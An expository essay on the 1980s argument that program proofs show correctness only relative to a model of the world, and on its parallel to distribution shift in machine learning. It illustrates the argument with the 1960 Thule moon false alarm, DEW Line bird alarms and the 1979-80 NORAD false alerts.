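# Correctness relative to a model of the world, and its return as distribution shift

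## Proving, testing and training: the terms of the argument

Correctness relative to a model is the idea that proofs and tests can't show a computer program to be right outright, because they only compare it with a description of its task and the surroundings in which it will run. If the description omits something that matters, the program can pass every proof and test and still do the wrong thing in use. Computer scientists argued this point in the 1980s in a debate over nuclear warning systems. Distribution shift is a term from machine learning, in which a program learns its rule from examples. It means any difference between the data engineers used to train or test the program and the data it receives later. A program that scored well before such a shift may do badly after it. The two ideas seem similar but have separate literatures.

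The critics of the 1980s were mostly computer professionals. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces the American group to a mailing list about nuclear war that researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center started in 1981. A year later the group took the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, and Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox, became its first president. Henry Thompson, of Edinburgh University's department of artificial intelligence, wrote with its British counterpart, Computing and Social Responsibility. Both groups feared launch-on-warning, a strategy in which a country fires its missiles as soon as its sensors report an attack, before any enemy warhead has exploded.

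The strategy left very little time. According to Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, a missile from the Soviet Union took about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and American radars could detect it about halfway through its flight. The Soviet side would have had twelve minutes or less against the Pershing II missiles in Western Europe. Thompson, in *There Will Always Be Another Moonrise*, put the flight time of the newest missiles on both sides in Europe at eight minutes. Planners therefore looked to computers, and Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, described proposed systems that would decide in seconds, too quickly for a person to intervene.

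### An alarm written by hand

Suppose an alarm must ring when a missile rises over the horizon and stay silent otherwise. This requirement is a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do, as distinct from how it does it. However, the program receives only numbers from a radar. In this example, the radar sweeps the sky every few seconds, follows one object, and reports the angle above the horizon at which the echo came back. The engineers then need a narrower specification in terms of those numbers. It could require that, after each sweep, the alarm rings if and only if the last three angles are strictly increasing (e1 < e2 < e3).

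An environment model is the description of the outside world, written or merely assumed, on which a specification, proof, test or simulation relies. The model that links the sentence about missiles to the sentence about angles is that every missile produces three rising angles and nothing else does. The alarm depends on this model even if nobody wrote it down. Either half can be false. A missile might leave the beam before the third sweep, and other things rise in the sky, including the moon, which set off an American warning radar in Greenland in 1960. Borning regards mistakes at this level as the most pernicious, because the specification expresses a system's connection with the outside world.

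The program keeps a counter, which starts at zero and stays there on the first sweep because there is no earlier angle to compare. On each later sweep, it adds one to the counter if the new angle is larger than the previous one, and otherwise resets the counter to zero. The alarm rings whenever the counter is two or more.

Verification is a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, and for a program this small the proof takes only a few lines. It shows that after every sweep the counter equals the number of consecutive rises ending at that sweep. This is true after the first sweep, when there have been no rises and the counter is zero. If it is true after one sweep, it is also true after the next, because a larger angle adds one to both the run of rises and the counter, while any other angle ends the run and makes the program set the counter to zero. The counter is therefore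 two or more exactly when the last three angles are in increasing order.

This argument covers every sequence of angles there could be. That is the attraction of the method: as Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, explains, a proof removes the need to try inputs one at a time, a job that nobody can finish when the inputs are infinitely many. But the word "missile" does not occur in the proof. Anyone who wants a theorem about missiles has to add the environment model as a premise, and Wing's notation has a place for it:

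E, M ⊨ P

M is the program, P is the property it should have, and E is the description of its environment. The symbol ⊨ means "satisfies". Let P be "the alarm rings if and only if a missile is rising", and let E be "missiles, and only missiles, produce three rising angles". The theorem that M satisfies P given E is then true, but it applies to the real world only as far as E is accurate.

Engineers can make E generous, so that it allows more behaviour than the world could produce. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a survey of the obstacles to proofs about AI systems, puts environment modelling first among five challenges and notes that environment models are typically generous in this way. The proof about the counter also uses a generous model, since it lets the angle jump in ways that no flying object could cause. But this helps only with the variables that someone has listed,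 and the survey adds that for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to define them all. If nobody listed the object's distance as a variable for the alarm, letting the angle take every conceivable value will not account for distance.

To test a program, someone runs it on a chosen input and compares the result with the one the specification requires. For example, the alarm should ring for angles of 1, 3 and 6 degrees, but not for 1, 3 and 2. A test on the real machine can expose a faulty chip or a loose cable, which the proof about the counter does not cover. But each test covers only one case, and the tester relies on the environment model both to choose which echoes to try and to decide the right answer for each. Borning describes a typical military contract as requiring one test for every item in the specification, so the required tests omit any circumstance that the specification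 missed.

Trials in actual use are different, because the inputs come from the world. Borning thought that only such trials could justify confidence in a complex system. For a missile alarm, the conditions of actual use include a nuclear attack. In January 1986 the British MP Tam Dalyell put the objections of Thompson and his colleagues to the Defence Secretary. *Strategic Defence Initiative*, the Hansard record of the parliamentary exchange, includes his remark that the American plan for a missile shield could not be tested without a spare planet.

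### The same alarm, learned from examples

The engineers could also build the alarm without writing any rule about angles. They collect recorded radar tracks, and someone who knows what each object was labels its track +1 for a missile or −1 for anything else. A track together with its label is a labelled example. The engineers divide the examples into a training set, from which the program gets its rule, and a test set, which they hold back until after training and use only to count mistakes. Training produces a classifier, a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) formally describes a learning algorithm as taking the training set as input and returning one classifier from a given set of candidates.

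*Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes the Perceptron, one of the earliest learning algorithms and still a good illustration of how training works. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed it in 1957 to sort images of 20 by 20 pixels into two classes. It multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, it assigns the input to class +1, and otherwise to class −1. It changes the weights only after a mistake, adding the input's numbers to them if the correct class was +1 and subtracting the numbers if it was −1.

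Suppose each track consists of two numbers, the object's rate of climb and the strength of its echo, in convenient units. The training set contains one missile (3, 1) and one aircraft (1, 4), and both weights start at zero.

| Input | Right answer | Weights before | Sum | Result | Weights after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile (3, 1) | +1 | 0, 0 | 0 | mistake | 3, 1 |
| Aircraft (1, 4) | −1 | 3, 1 | 7 | mistake | 2, −3 |
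| Missile (3, 1) | +1 | 2, −3 | 3 | right | 2, −3 |
| Aircraft (1, 4) | −1 | 2, −3 | −10 | right | 2, −3 |

After two corrections, the classifier gets both examples right. It rings when twice the rate of climb exceeds three times the strength of the echo. Nobody chose that rule or wrote down what distinguishes a missile from an aircraft. The labels take the place of a specification, but they give the right answer only for these two tracks. Modern classifiers may have millions of weights instead of two, but they also get their weights by correction against examples.

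The size of the sum is useful as well as its sign. Engineers often convert it into a confidence score, a number between 0 and 1 that they read as the estimated probability of a missile. A common formula for a sum s is 1/(1 + e^−s), which turns the missile's 3 into about 0.95 and the aircraft's −10 into almost 0. Someone must then choose the threshold above which the alarm rings. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) describes the usual way to display that choice, a curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The true-positive rate is the share of missiles for which the alarm rings, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless objects for which it rings. Suppose a test set holds 100 missiles and 900 harmless objects. With the threshold at 0.5, the alarm might catch 98 of the missiles and ring for 18 harmless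 objects, which gives rates of 98 per cent and 2 per cent. With the threshold at 0.9, it might catch 85 missiles and ring for 9 harmless objects. The curve shows both rates at each threshold, but people still have to decide how many more missed missiles they would accept to have fewer false alarms.

A high confidence score does not mean that the training set held anything similar. A track with a climb rate of 30 and an echo strength of 1 is far from both examples in the table, yet its sum is 57 and its confidence score is 1 to more than twenty decimal places.

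To use mistakes on the test set to draw conclusions about tracks that nobody has recorded yet, statisticians treat each example as a random draw from a distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible combination of track and label. Hardt and Recht trace this way of thinking to the astronomer Edmond Halley, who in 1693 drew up a table of survival by age from the records of Breslau, a town with a small, stable population and little migration. From it he derived a formula for pricing life annuities, which the English Crown was then selling. Halley didn't need a theory of why people die, but he did need later deaths to follow the pattern of earlier ones. Using his table to price annuities for English buyers also required people in England to die at the same rates as people in Breslau.

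The same requirement applies to the alarm. If the training tracks, the test tracks and the tracks of the coming years are all independent draws from one distribution, the error rate on the test set is a fair estimate of the error rate in service. A different draw of examples would have led to a different classifier, so *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* allows guarantees only at some level of probability. The larger worry is whether the examples come from the same distribution as the tracks in service. No country has recordings of a nuclear missile attack, so the examples of missiles would have to come from test launches or simulation, and the harmless examples from whatever crossed the beam while the recorder was running. If the recorder ran only while the moon was down, neither set of examples can establish how the alarm will respond when the moon comes up.

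### Two gaps or one

Wing writes the problem for learned programs as D, M ⊨ P, in almost the same notation as before. The data D replace the environment E, and they include both the available examples and the unseen data the program must later handle. To prove anything about the unseen data, someone must first describe them. Wing asks how anyone could trust that description, since it seems to rest on the same assumptions used to build the program. She compares this to the older problem of having to assume that E and P are correct before starting a proof. On this view, the distribution is a model of the environment, and a learned alarm set off by the moon fails in the same way as the radar in Greenland did.

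The parallel is not exact, however. Engineers can write out an environment model, and a colleague can read it and object that other things rise in the sky, but people know the distribution of radar tracks only through samples. Wing also points to a difference in what a proof should cover. A conventional proof holds for all inputs, whereas an alarm needs to work only for the distributions that the real world produces, and Wing lists how to specify that class as an open question. Recordings have an advantage over a written model, since they may contain flocks of birds and odd weather that no designer would have thought to list. But a learned classifier can take the wrong rule from good examples, as the one in the table may have done by relying on the strength of the echo, and the hand-written counter has no obvious equivalent of this failure. These differences leave open whether a learned system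 that fails on data unlike its training data shows the gap between model and world that Smith and Thompson described, or something else.

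## The moon and the birds on the early-warning radars

The radar that reported the rising moon as a missile attack stood at Thule, on the west coast of Greenland. It was the first station of the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the United States built to give about fifteen minutes' warning of Soviet missiles coming over the Arctic. Smith later cited the alarm in arguing that a proof compares a program only with a model of the world. The many later retellings differ on the date, the mood and who worked out the cause.

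According to Ray, in *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Force set out its requirements in November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. It wanted a system that would work in all weather and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirements does not mention the moon. The contractor, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), built four fixed antennas at Thule, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each antenna sent out two flat, fan-shaped beams, at 3.5 and 7 degrees above the horizon. Computers estimated an object's path from its position, course and speed. The plans also included a second type of radar to track single objects and help weed out false alarms, but money was short, and RCA did not finish the first of these at Thule until July 1961.

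### The alarm at Thule

Stone and Banner give the fullest account of the alarm in *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, written forty years later for the journal of Lincoln Laboratory, the research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that helped design the system. The station automatically sent warnings to the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado Springs, starting at the lowest threat level and rising rapidly to the highest. Before NORAD could alert the President and the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, its staff had to confirm the warning by telephone with the radar site. An Air Force captain at Thule asked for time because he thought the radar was malfunctioning. He switched off the transmitter in the sector producing the alarms, the echoes stopped, and he concluded that they came from the moon.

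This test ruled out a faulty receiver and a Soviet jammer, because signals from either would have continued after the transmitter was turned off. It did not rule out missiles, whose echoes would also have stopped. The captain could have told the moon from missiles by the delay, since echoes from the moon would have kept arriving for about two and a half seconds, while those from missiles would have stopped almost at once. Stone and Banner do not mention whether he noticed this or what else made him think of the moon.

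Stone and Banner date the alarm to 6 September 1960. Most accounts give 5 October, including *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a history that Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues wrote for the Pentagon at the Institute for Defense Analyses in 1975. The later date is more likely, because Stone and Banner also place the alarm in the station's first phase of operation, which began on 30 September according to Wainstein and colleagues and on 1 October according to Ray. But RCA had the radars in place by August, and the moon also rose while engineers were testing them, so there may have been more than one alarm.

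The sources also disagree about how seriously people took the alarm. Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, a profile of the RCA engineer Brainerd Holmes, described a "frantic flap" across the continent, with bombers poised on the runways, and said Holmes solved the puzzle himself after a telephone call got him out of bed in New Jersey. Wainstein and colleagues report that the echoes appeared in only one of the fans, that the computers predicted no points of impact, and that NORAD and the Strategic Air Command both treated the alarm as false. Their account is more specific and explains the calm, since an attack without any targets was hard to believe. Time had reason to dramatize the event in a profile of Holmes, but an official history also has reason to portray officers as calm.

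Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, adds that the radar's signals indicated an attack with a certainty of 99.9 per cent. Neither Stone and Banner nor Wainstein and colleagues give this number. Stone and Banner describe a scale of threat levels, and the top of such a scale is not a measured probability. Even a sound figure would be easy to misread, because a radar could detect 99.9 per cent of real attacks and almost all of its alarms could still be false if attacks were far rarer than false alarms.

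### How a distant echo reads as a near one

A radar measures distance by timing. It sends out a pulse of radio waves, which travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second, and waits for the echo. If the echo arrives after t seconds, the distance R to the object is

R = ct/2

where c is the speed of light and the division by two allows for the journey out and back. BMEWS had to detect missiles up to 4,800 kilometres away, and an echo from that distance takes 32 milliseconds. The moon is 384,400 kilometres away on average, so its echo takes 2.56 seconds, about eighty times as long.

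A radar designed for missiles need wait only 32 milliseconds before it sends the next pulse, and the computer then measures each echo from the most recent pulse. Stone and Banner give no pulse rate for the radars at Thule, but an interval that just covers 4,800 kilometres shows the effect. By the time an echo returns from the moon, the radar has sent 80 more pulses. The computer starts its measurement from the last of them, which amounts to subtracting 4,800 kilometres from the true distance 80 times:

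384,400 − 80 × 4,800 = 400

The radar would therefore show the moon as an object 400 kilometres away. The moon's real distance varies by tens of thousands of kilometres over a month, so the remainder could be anything from zero to 4,800. But the engineers expected to find missiles at every distance in that range.

The echo also had to be strong enough to detect. Its strength falls with the fourth power of the distance. Lincoln Laboratory had built a development model for BMEWS at Millstone Hill in Massachusetts, designed to detect a target of one square metre at 4,800 kilometres. The moon is about eighty times as far away, which makes an echo about 41 million times weaker, so the same radar could detect a target there only if it measured at least about 41 square kilometres. The moon's disc covers about 9.5 million square kilometres, and although it reflects only a small part of the signal,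 its echo is still far stronger than the minimum the radar could detect.

RCA's first remedy was what Stone and Banner call a low-perigee test. They don't explain it, but the perigee is an orbit's nearest point to the earth, and a missile on its way to a city follows a path whose perigee is underground. Presumably the computer discarded any object whose calculated perigee was too high. The test removed most, but not all, of the false alarms from the moon, as one would expect if the calculation started from a false distance.

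In December 1960 Lincoln Laboratory sent a team to Thule, where one member realized that the radar could change its frequency about every two seconds, so that the receiver would be tuned to another frequency when an echo came back from the moon. Echoes from missiles would return within 32 milliseconds, so the radar would lose at most the few in flight at each change, about 1.6 per cent of the total. The scheme needs at least three frequencies, because with two the radar would return to the first after four seconds, in time to receive the last moon echoes from the first period. The team presented the idea to NORAD's commander on 20 January 1961, fifteen weeks after the alarm if the October date is right. After this change to the radar, the moon caused no more false alarms.

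The new method, changing the frequency, was better because it relied only on the fact that the moon is far away, whereas the low-perigee test needed a correctly calculated path. It would have done little about a large object at 100,000 kilometres, whose echo returns in two-thirds of a second. This didn't matter in 1961, but only because there was no such object.

### What the engineers already knew

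Some of the people closest to the system's design had been studying radar echoes from the moon for two years, although Wright describes the moon's echo as a problem that no one had considered when designing the system. Stone and Banner report that the transmitter, receiver and filters of the BMEWS search radars were modelled on those at Millstone. In 1958 Millstone was the most powerful radar yet used to observe the moon, and a group under Gordon Pettengill used it to confirm echoes that other radars had already recorded. On 6 June 1959, at the opening of a twin radar in Saskatchewan, the Millstone site sent a recorded greeting from President Eisenhower to the Canadian prime minister by bouncing it off the moon. A few months after the alarm at Thule, the Pentagon's research and engineering office noted in an assessment of missile defence (DDR&E, 1961) that radar echoes from the moon, considered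 remarkable only a few years earlier, were now numerous and powerful.

The environment model for Thule therefore left out something that people on the project had measured. Lincoln Laboratory had also used Millstone to study how meteors and the aurora, the kinds of disturbance the Air Force had listed, would affect the false-alarm rate of BMEWS, but it studied the moon as astronomy. No one in these accounts explains why the result did not carry over, but the two settings were different. An astronomer who has just pointed an antenna at the moon knows what is producing the echo and how long it should take. The computers at Thule received only the echo, and their program apparently could not check where the moon was.

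The incident shows that a warning system can work exactly as its engineers intended and still be wrong about the world. It doesn't show that the missing fact was unforeseeable, because a reviewer who thought to compare the Millstone results with the requirements for Thule could have found the problem on paper.

### Birds on the DEW Line

Birds were a different problem, because the engineers did think of them. The Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line was a chain of radars across Alaska and northern Canada that began operating in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. The Air Force wanted about ten people at each station, which was too few to watch the screens constantly, and people were poor at it anyway. *Distant Early Warning Line Radars* (Naka and Ward, 2000) describes an experiment in which observers in a dark room had to press a button whenever a needle moved, about once a minute. After twenty minutes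 they missed 40 per cent of the movements. Naka's job was to design an automatic alarm.

The alarm compared the strength of the received signal with a threshold and rang if the signal was stronger. The antenna covered 100 directions in each turn, and the alarm monitored six bands of distance in each direction. At two turns a minute, the number of decisions a day came to

100 × 6 × 2 × 1,440 = 1,728,000

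where 1,440 is the number of minutes in a day. The engineers wanted one false alarm a day, so the chance of a false alarm at any one decision had to be about six in ten million. Naka worked out a procedure that crews could use to set the threshold for this rate.

The calculation allows for only one cause of false alarms, random electrical noise in the receiver. Naka and Ward mention echoes from the ground, the sea, rain and the aurora, but leave them out of the calculation. If another cause set off the alarm once in every 100,000 decisions, it would add about 17 false alarms a day to the one that the engineers had planned for. The DEW Line eventually had 57 stations, and if all of them had followed this design, the total would have risen from 57 false alarms a day to more than a thousand. The original calculation would still have been correct about noise, and a more careful analysis of the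 noise would not have revealed the other cause. Crews couldn't simply raise the threshold, because a strong echo from a flock of birds is a real signal, and a setting high enough to exclude it might also exclude a distant bomber.

One such cause turned up before the radars reached the Arctic. In 1953 the laboratory sent two of its first ten sets to Illinois for crews to practise on. The laboratory had told the crews to connect the radars to a stable power supply, but they kept that supply for the communications equipment and ran the radars from the one that powered the heating and ventilating compressors. The compressors set off many false alarms when they started, and the crews reported that the radars were not working.

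The main radars also left a gap near the ground, where an aircraft flying below about 2,000 feet could pass undetected halfway between two stations. Lincoln Laboratory filled the gap with Flutter, a bistatic radar, which has its transmitter and receiver at separate sites. Canadian engineers had tried pointing the two antennas straight at each other, so that an aircraft crossing the line between them would disturb the signal. Lincoln's engineers thought this design would pick up too many low-flying birds. To exclude birds, they added a filter based on the Doppler effect, the shift in a signal's frequency when it bounces off a moving object. A bird flies much more slowly than a bomber and usually causes a smaller shift, so the filter removed small shifts.

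However, the shift depends on direction as well as speed. Naka and Ward give a formula for an aircraft crossing the line between a transmitter and a receiver 30 miles apart. For a bomber flying at 400 miles an hour and 5,000 feet, halfway between the two sites and half a mile from the line, the shift is only about 16 hertz. By the same physics, a bird approaching both sites along that line at 40 miles an hour produces a shift of about 48 hertz. A filter that excluded the bird would therefore exclude the bomber too, so the engineers also turned the antennas at an angle to the line, to favour places where aircraft produced larger shifts.

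They put 60 of these radars on the DEW Line. Birds still set off many false alarms, and so did bush pilots, who fly small planes in remote country. The Flutter radars went out of use after a few years. Crews also turned off the automatic alarms on the larger search radars, probably because they had trouble tuning one component. Naka and Ward, who had good reason to present the project as a success, admit that the first alarms "did not endear themselves to the operating crews".

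The engineers' model of the surroundings included birds, but it was not accurate enough to separate them from bombers in practice. The bush pilots caused a different kind of error. They were flying aircraft through the beam, so the radar detected what it was designed to detect. But the line was built to warn of hostile aircraft, and the radar could not distinguish those from other aircraft.

### Geese and swans

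The best-known bird story is less well documented. In *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*, Bracken says that the DEW Line mistook a flock of Canadian geese for Soviet bombers in the 1950s, a story he calls part of the "lore of the nuclear age". He gives no date, station or witness. Naka and Ward's account makes part of the story plausible, since birds often set off alarms on the line. But they describe these alarms as a nuisance to the station crews, and mention neither geese nor a report of an attack reaching headquarters. The bird alarms can therefore be used as evidence, but the goose story is better treated as legend.

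Bracken says more about a flock of swans over Turkey that was mistaken for jets. On the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising, the American military headquarters in Europe received reports that unidentified jets were over Turkey and that the Turkish air force had gone on alert. There were also reports of a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The supposed jets were the swans, picked up on radar. The fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had come down because of a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise.

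This account has a date, a place and a named witness, General Andrew Goodpaster, who reportedly feared that the reports might set off NATO's plan for nuclear war. It is still second-hand, and Bracken doesn't explain how anyone established that the echoes were swans. He is more interested in the coincidence. Each report had a harmless explanation, but officers who received all four in one night had good reason to connect them. If that is right, a designer who estimates the rate of each false alarm separately will miss the danger, because people respond to the combination, most strongly in a crisis.

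### Real signals and faults inside the machine

The moon, the birds and the swans all returned real echoes to working radars. In two later alarms, the sensors also responded to something natural. In May 1967, radio noise from a solar storm interfered with BMEWS radars, and American officers at first suspected Soviet jamming. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported the launch of several American missiles, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, although much of the detail in the popular story comes from interviews he gave years later.

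A less famous case resembles the one at Thule even more closely. On 3 October 1979, the radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an object coming in from space as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Carter's national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard about it by phone at four in the morning. The Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes how he wondered what to do with the four or five minutes he thought were left.

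Popular lists of false alarms usually put these incidents next to two others that had no outside cause. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Newspapers reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) calls this a distortion. Software that simulated an attack was being used to test NORAD's computers, and for some reason its output reached the live display. NORAD's commander later conceded that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the President would have commanded a nuclear war, without the President on board.

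The second fault appeared on 3 June 1980 and again three days later. NORAD's computers regularly sent messages giving the number of missiles detected as 000. A faulty 46-cent chip apparently changed some of the zeros to twos, so the messages showed first 2 missiles and then 200. Bomber crews started their engines. Commanders called off the response after finding that the satellites and radars showed nothing unusual. Hart and Goldwater investigated both incidents for the Senate Armed Services Committee in *Report on Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

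In 1980 the commanders could check the messages against the sensors, and engineers could replace the chip. At Thule the alarm came from the sensor itself, and replacing every part with a perfect copy would have produced the same alarm at the next moonrise. The Thule alarm therefore supports an argument about the description of the world that the engineers had worked from, whereas the chip failure supports one about reliable hardware. Even the chip's role is uncertain, however. In July 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, and Carter wrote an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

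## The 1985 argument that a proof covers only the model

Smith wrote *The Limits of Correctness* for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, part of a physicians' congress that opened in Budapest on 28 June 1985. He asked whether the Thule alarm would still have happened if someone had first proved the warning program correct. The question was topical because the Defense Department had spent many millions of dollars on program verification over the previous ten years. He answered that there was no reason to think a proof would have revealed the problem with the moon.

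His main argument for this answer applies to short programs as well as long ones, so it would hold even if better tools could one day verify much longer programs. Length was a further obstacle at the time, because researchers could verify a few hundred lines at most, whereas the software for the American missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, would run to at least ten million.

### From representations to actions

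Smith starts from the claim that computers work by manipulating representations, which are formulas inside the machine that stand for facts about something outside it. His slogan is "no computation without representation". A program that sets drug doses, for example, contains a number that stands for the patient's weight.

Representations in turn depend on a model, because someone has to decide which facts to represent and how. The designer of the drug program might make the absorption rate proportional to the patient's weight or body surface area, or use a formula that includes age and sex. Traffic light designers assumed that vehicles contain enough metal to trigger a detector under the road and that they cross a junction within a certain time. Cyclists often have trouble with such lights, and Smith once saw the cross-light turn green when a tractor was only halfway across.

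Every model leaves things out, and Smith does not regard this as a fault. The blueprint of a hospital shows the beams but not the proteins in the wood. Someone who tried to consider everything would be unable to act.

Actions, however, take place in the whole world. The drug program calculates with the patient's weight, but the patient who receives the drug may also have an allergy. Computers land real planes and control real missiles, so a fact missing from the model can still affect the result. Smith had drawn the same contrast a year earlier in his lecture notes, *Semantics, Mind, and Failure* (1984), remarking that rain could wash away Highway 1 but not anyone's model of it.

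He put these ideas into a diagram with three parts:

computer — model — world

The part on the left could equally be a program, a description or a thought. It relates to the world only through the model, which Smith compared to a pair of glasses. Logicians have a precise theory of the link between computer and model, called model theory. It deals with how descriptions and programs correspond to a model that someone has already chosen, not with how well that model fits the world. Program verification grew out of this tradition. Smith thought there was no theory of the link between model and world. One reason he gave was that logicians had developed their methods mainly for mathematics, whose subject matter already consists of abstract structures, so they rarely had to ask whether a model fitted anything else.

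The limit on proofs follows from the diagram. Verifiers compare a program with a specification, and people write both in terms of the same model. If the model leaves out the moon, the specification doesn't mention it and the program has no instructions for it. The program can then match the specification perfectly and still do the wrong thing in the real world.

### A wrong specification and a wrong model

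A program that has been proved correct can disappoint its owners in two ways, and Smith illustrates one of them with a program for factoring numbers. The specification requires the program to take a number C and produce numbers A and B such that A × B = C. Suppose the program tries A = 1, 2, 3 and so on until A divides C exactly, then sets B to C/A. The proof is short. The program stops only when A divides C, and A × (C/A) = C, so the answers always meet the specification.

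The programmer then enters 14, expecting 2 and 7, and gets 1 and 14. Every whole number is divisible by 1, so the program always stops on its first attempt. The proof is still valid, because 1 × 14 is 14. The programmer wanted factors other than 1 and the number itself but forgot to specify that.

Smith's improved specification adds that neither A nor B may be 1, but a program that returned −1 and −14 would still satisfy it. If the programmer also rules out negative numbers, no program can meet the specification for prime numbers such as 13, whose only positive factors are 1 and 13. Smith doesn't mention this mistake, which an attempt at a proof would expose. The attempt would not expose the two earlier mistakes, because a program could easily meet those specifications. Smith did value attempts at proof because they make people state their model fully, which often reveals errors that the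 finished proof would not identify.

His own lecture notes, *Semantics, Mind, and Failure*, contain what looks like an accidental example. They define the square root by the rule that if X is the square root of Y, then Y × Y = X, to show that a specification can describe a result without explaining how to compute it. The equation has X and Y swapped, so a program that met this specification would give 81 as the square root of 9.

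None of these mistakes concerns the outside world. The same notes point out that when a program is about mathematical objects, the model and the world are the same. At Thule, the Air Force knew that it wanted an alarm for missiles and not for other things in the sky, but the engineers' description of the sky was incomplete. In the notation used earlier for the hand-written alarm, E, M ⊨ P, the factoring program has the wrong P, while the Thule program had the wrong E. People can often find a wrong P by running a few examples and checking whether the answers are what they wanted, but they have to look at the world to find a wrong E.

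For a weapon, it may be unclear whose intention P should express. Smith imagines a public that wants peace. The President thinks peace requires a strong defence, the Defense Department thinks a strong defence requires nuclear weapons, and several steps later a technician has to write a program that distinguishes two volts from four on an incoming wire. A proof about that program covers only the last of these steps.

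His refrigerator example combines both problems. A buyer wants a contract so precise that any machine meeting it will be satisfactory. The contract requires an internal temperature between 3 and 6 degrees Celsius, a volume of half a cubic metre, a power consumption of no more than 200 watts and a manufacturing cost below $100. A cold plastic bag might qualify, and so might a machine that weighs more than a ton or flings projectiles at anyone who opens the door, because the buyer forgot to rule them out. The contract also excludes good refrigerators, since the temperature will rise above 6 degrees if a customer unplugs the refrigerator or runs a toaster inside it. The supplier would blame the customer, but the contract does not describe proper use. To add that description, the buyer would have to model the kitchen as well as the machine. Ordinary contracts work because the people who read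 them fill the gaps with common sense, which the programs of the time did not have.

### Relative consistency, simulation and use

Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" for computer scientists to call the result of a proof "correctness". He proposed "relative consistency", because the proof shows only that two formal descriptions agree. A failed proof gives no more reason to suspect the program than the specification, and in practice programmers usually adjust both until they match. Borning adopted "relative consistency" two years later and also called "proof of correctness" a misnomer.

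A simulation runs the program and makes it respond to events, but Smith argued that, like a proof, it checks only the link between computer and model, because its builders construct the events from a model too. If the engineers who overlooked the moon had built a simulated sky for the Thule radar, it would have had no moon either, and the program would have passed. An astronomer from Millstone, however, might well have included the moon. Comparing two independently made models can reveal what one of them lacks, but not an omission they share.

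Smith wanted people to ask whether a system is reliable, as they ask about each other. Someone sending a soldier to war does not expect every action to be correct. Orders are always incomplete, so the soldier has to interpret them, and a court martial may punish a soldier who obeys an order to murder civilians. People call someone reliable after long experience of how they behave when their instructions don't cover the situation. People come to trust most programs in a similar way, because the programs have worked tolerably well for a long time where they are used.

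Experience of this kind requires failures that users can survive. Smith mentions in *Semantics, Mind, and Failure* that the mail system at his research centre once went down because a message had an address of more than 80 characters. Such a failure is a nuisance, but engineers can then allow for longer addresses. A missile shield would get no comparable trial before a nuclear attack.

Smith also considered the suggestion that engineers should build responsibility into the computer. He objected that nobody knew what human responsibility consists of, and that even a responsible machine would still have to reason from partial models. People also reason from partial models, so he did not think that putting a person in charge was enough. He argued that it should be just as alarming for a person to decide within seconds to annihilate Europe as for a computer to do so. He suggested that treaty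 negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. In 1960, by his account, the officers assessing the alarm had time to consider that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York, which radar could not have shown.

### Thompson's argument about expert systems

Thompson wrote about expert systems, programs that apply rules their builders collected from human specialists. One was already in commercial use to help locate mineral deposits. Planners hoped others could judge from sensor readings whether an attack had begun, a task for which people might be too slow.

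He was willing to assume that the hardware would work and that the software would follow its specification exactly. He objected to the specification, which has to describe each situation and state what the program should do in it. A program can make reliable judgements, he argued, only if its designers have described in advance all the circumstances that may affect them. He thought this was impossible in principle for a decision to launch missiles.

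His everyday example is a billing program that subtracts the units a customer has already paid for from the total used and sends a bill for the difference. A customer who has used nothing since the last payment receives a bill for £0.00. The program has followed its rule correctly, but its designers did not think of this case. The company can apologise, and a programmer can add an exception. After some trial and error the specification will cover most of what happens, because account balances and units are simple things with clear boundaries. An infrared sensor reading is more ambiguous, because several different events can produce the same reading, and an observer may need to know the wider situation to work out which of them occurred.

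Thompson also cites the blackout that began near Niagara Falls in 1965 and spread across the north-eastern United States and part of Canada. He says that all the computers on the power grid worked as specified, but that the specification did not allow for that combination of generator problems. Borning lists the same blackout among failures outside computer systems. It is therefore weak evidence about software, although it shows how an unforeseen combination of faults can spread.

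Thompson did not object to every expert system. He thought it foolhardy to rely on an automatic decision when two conditions hold together:

- the situation is so complex and so dependent on context that a full description is extremely difficult;
- the designers cannot correct mistakes through the ordinary cycle of use, failure and modification.

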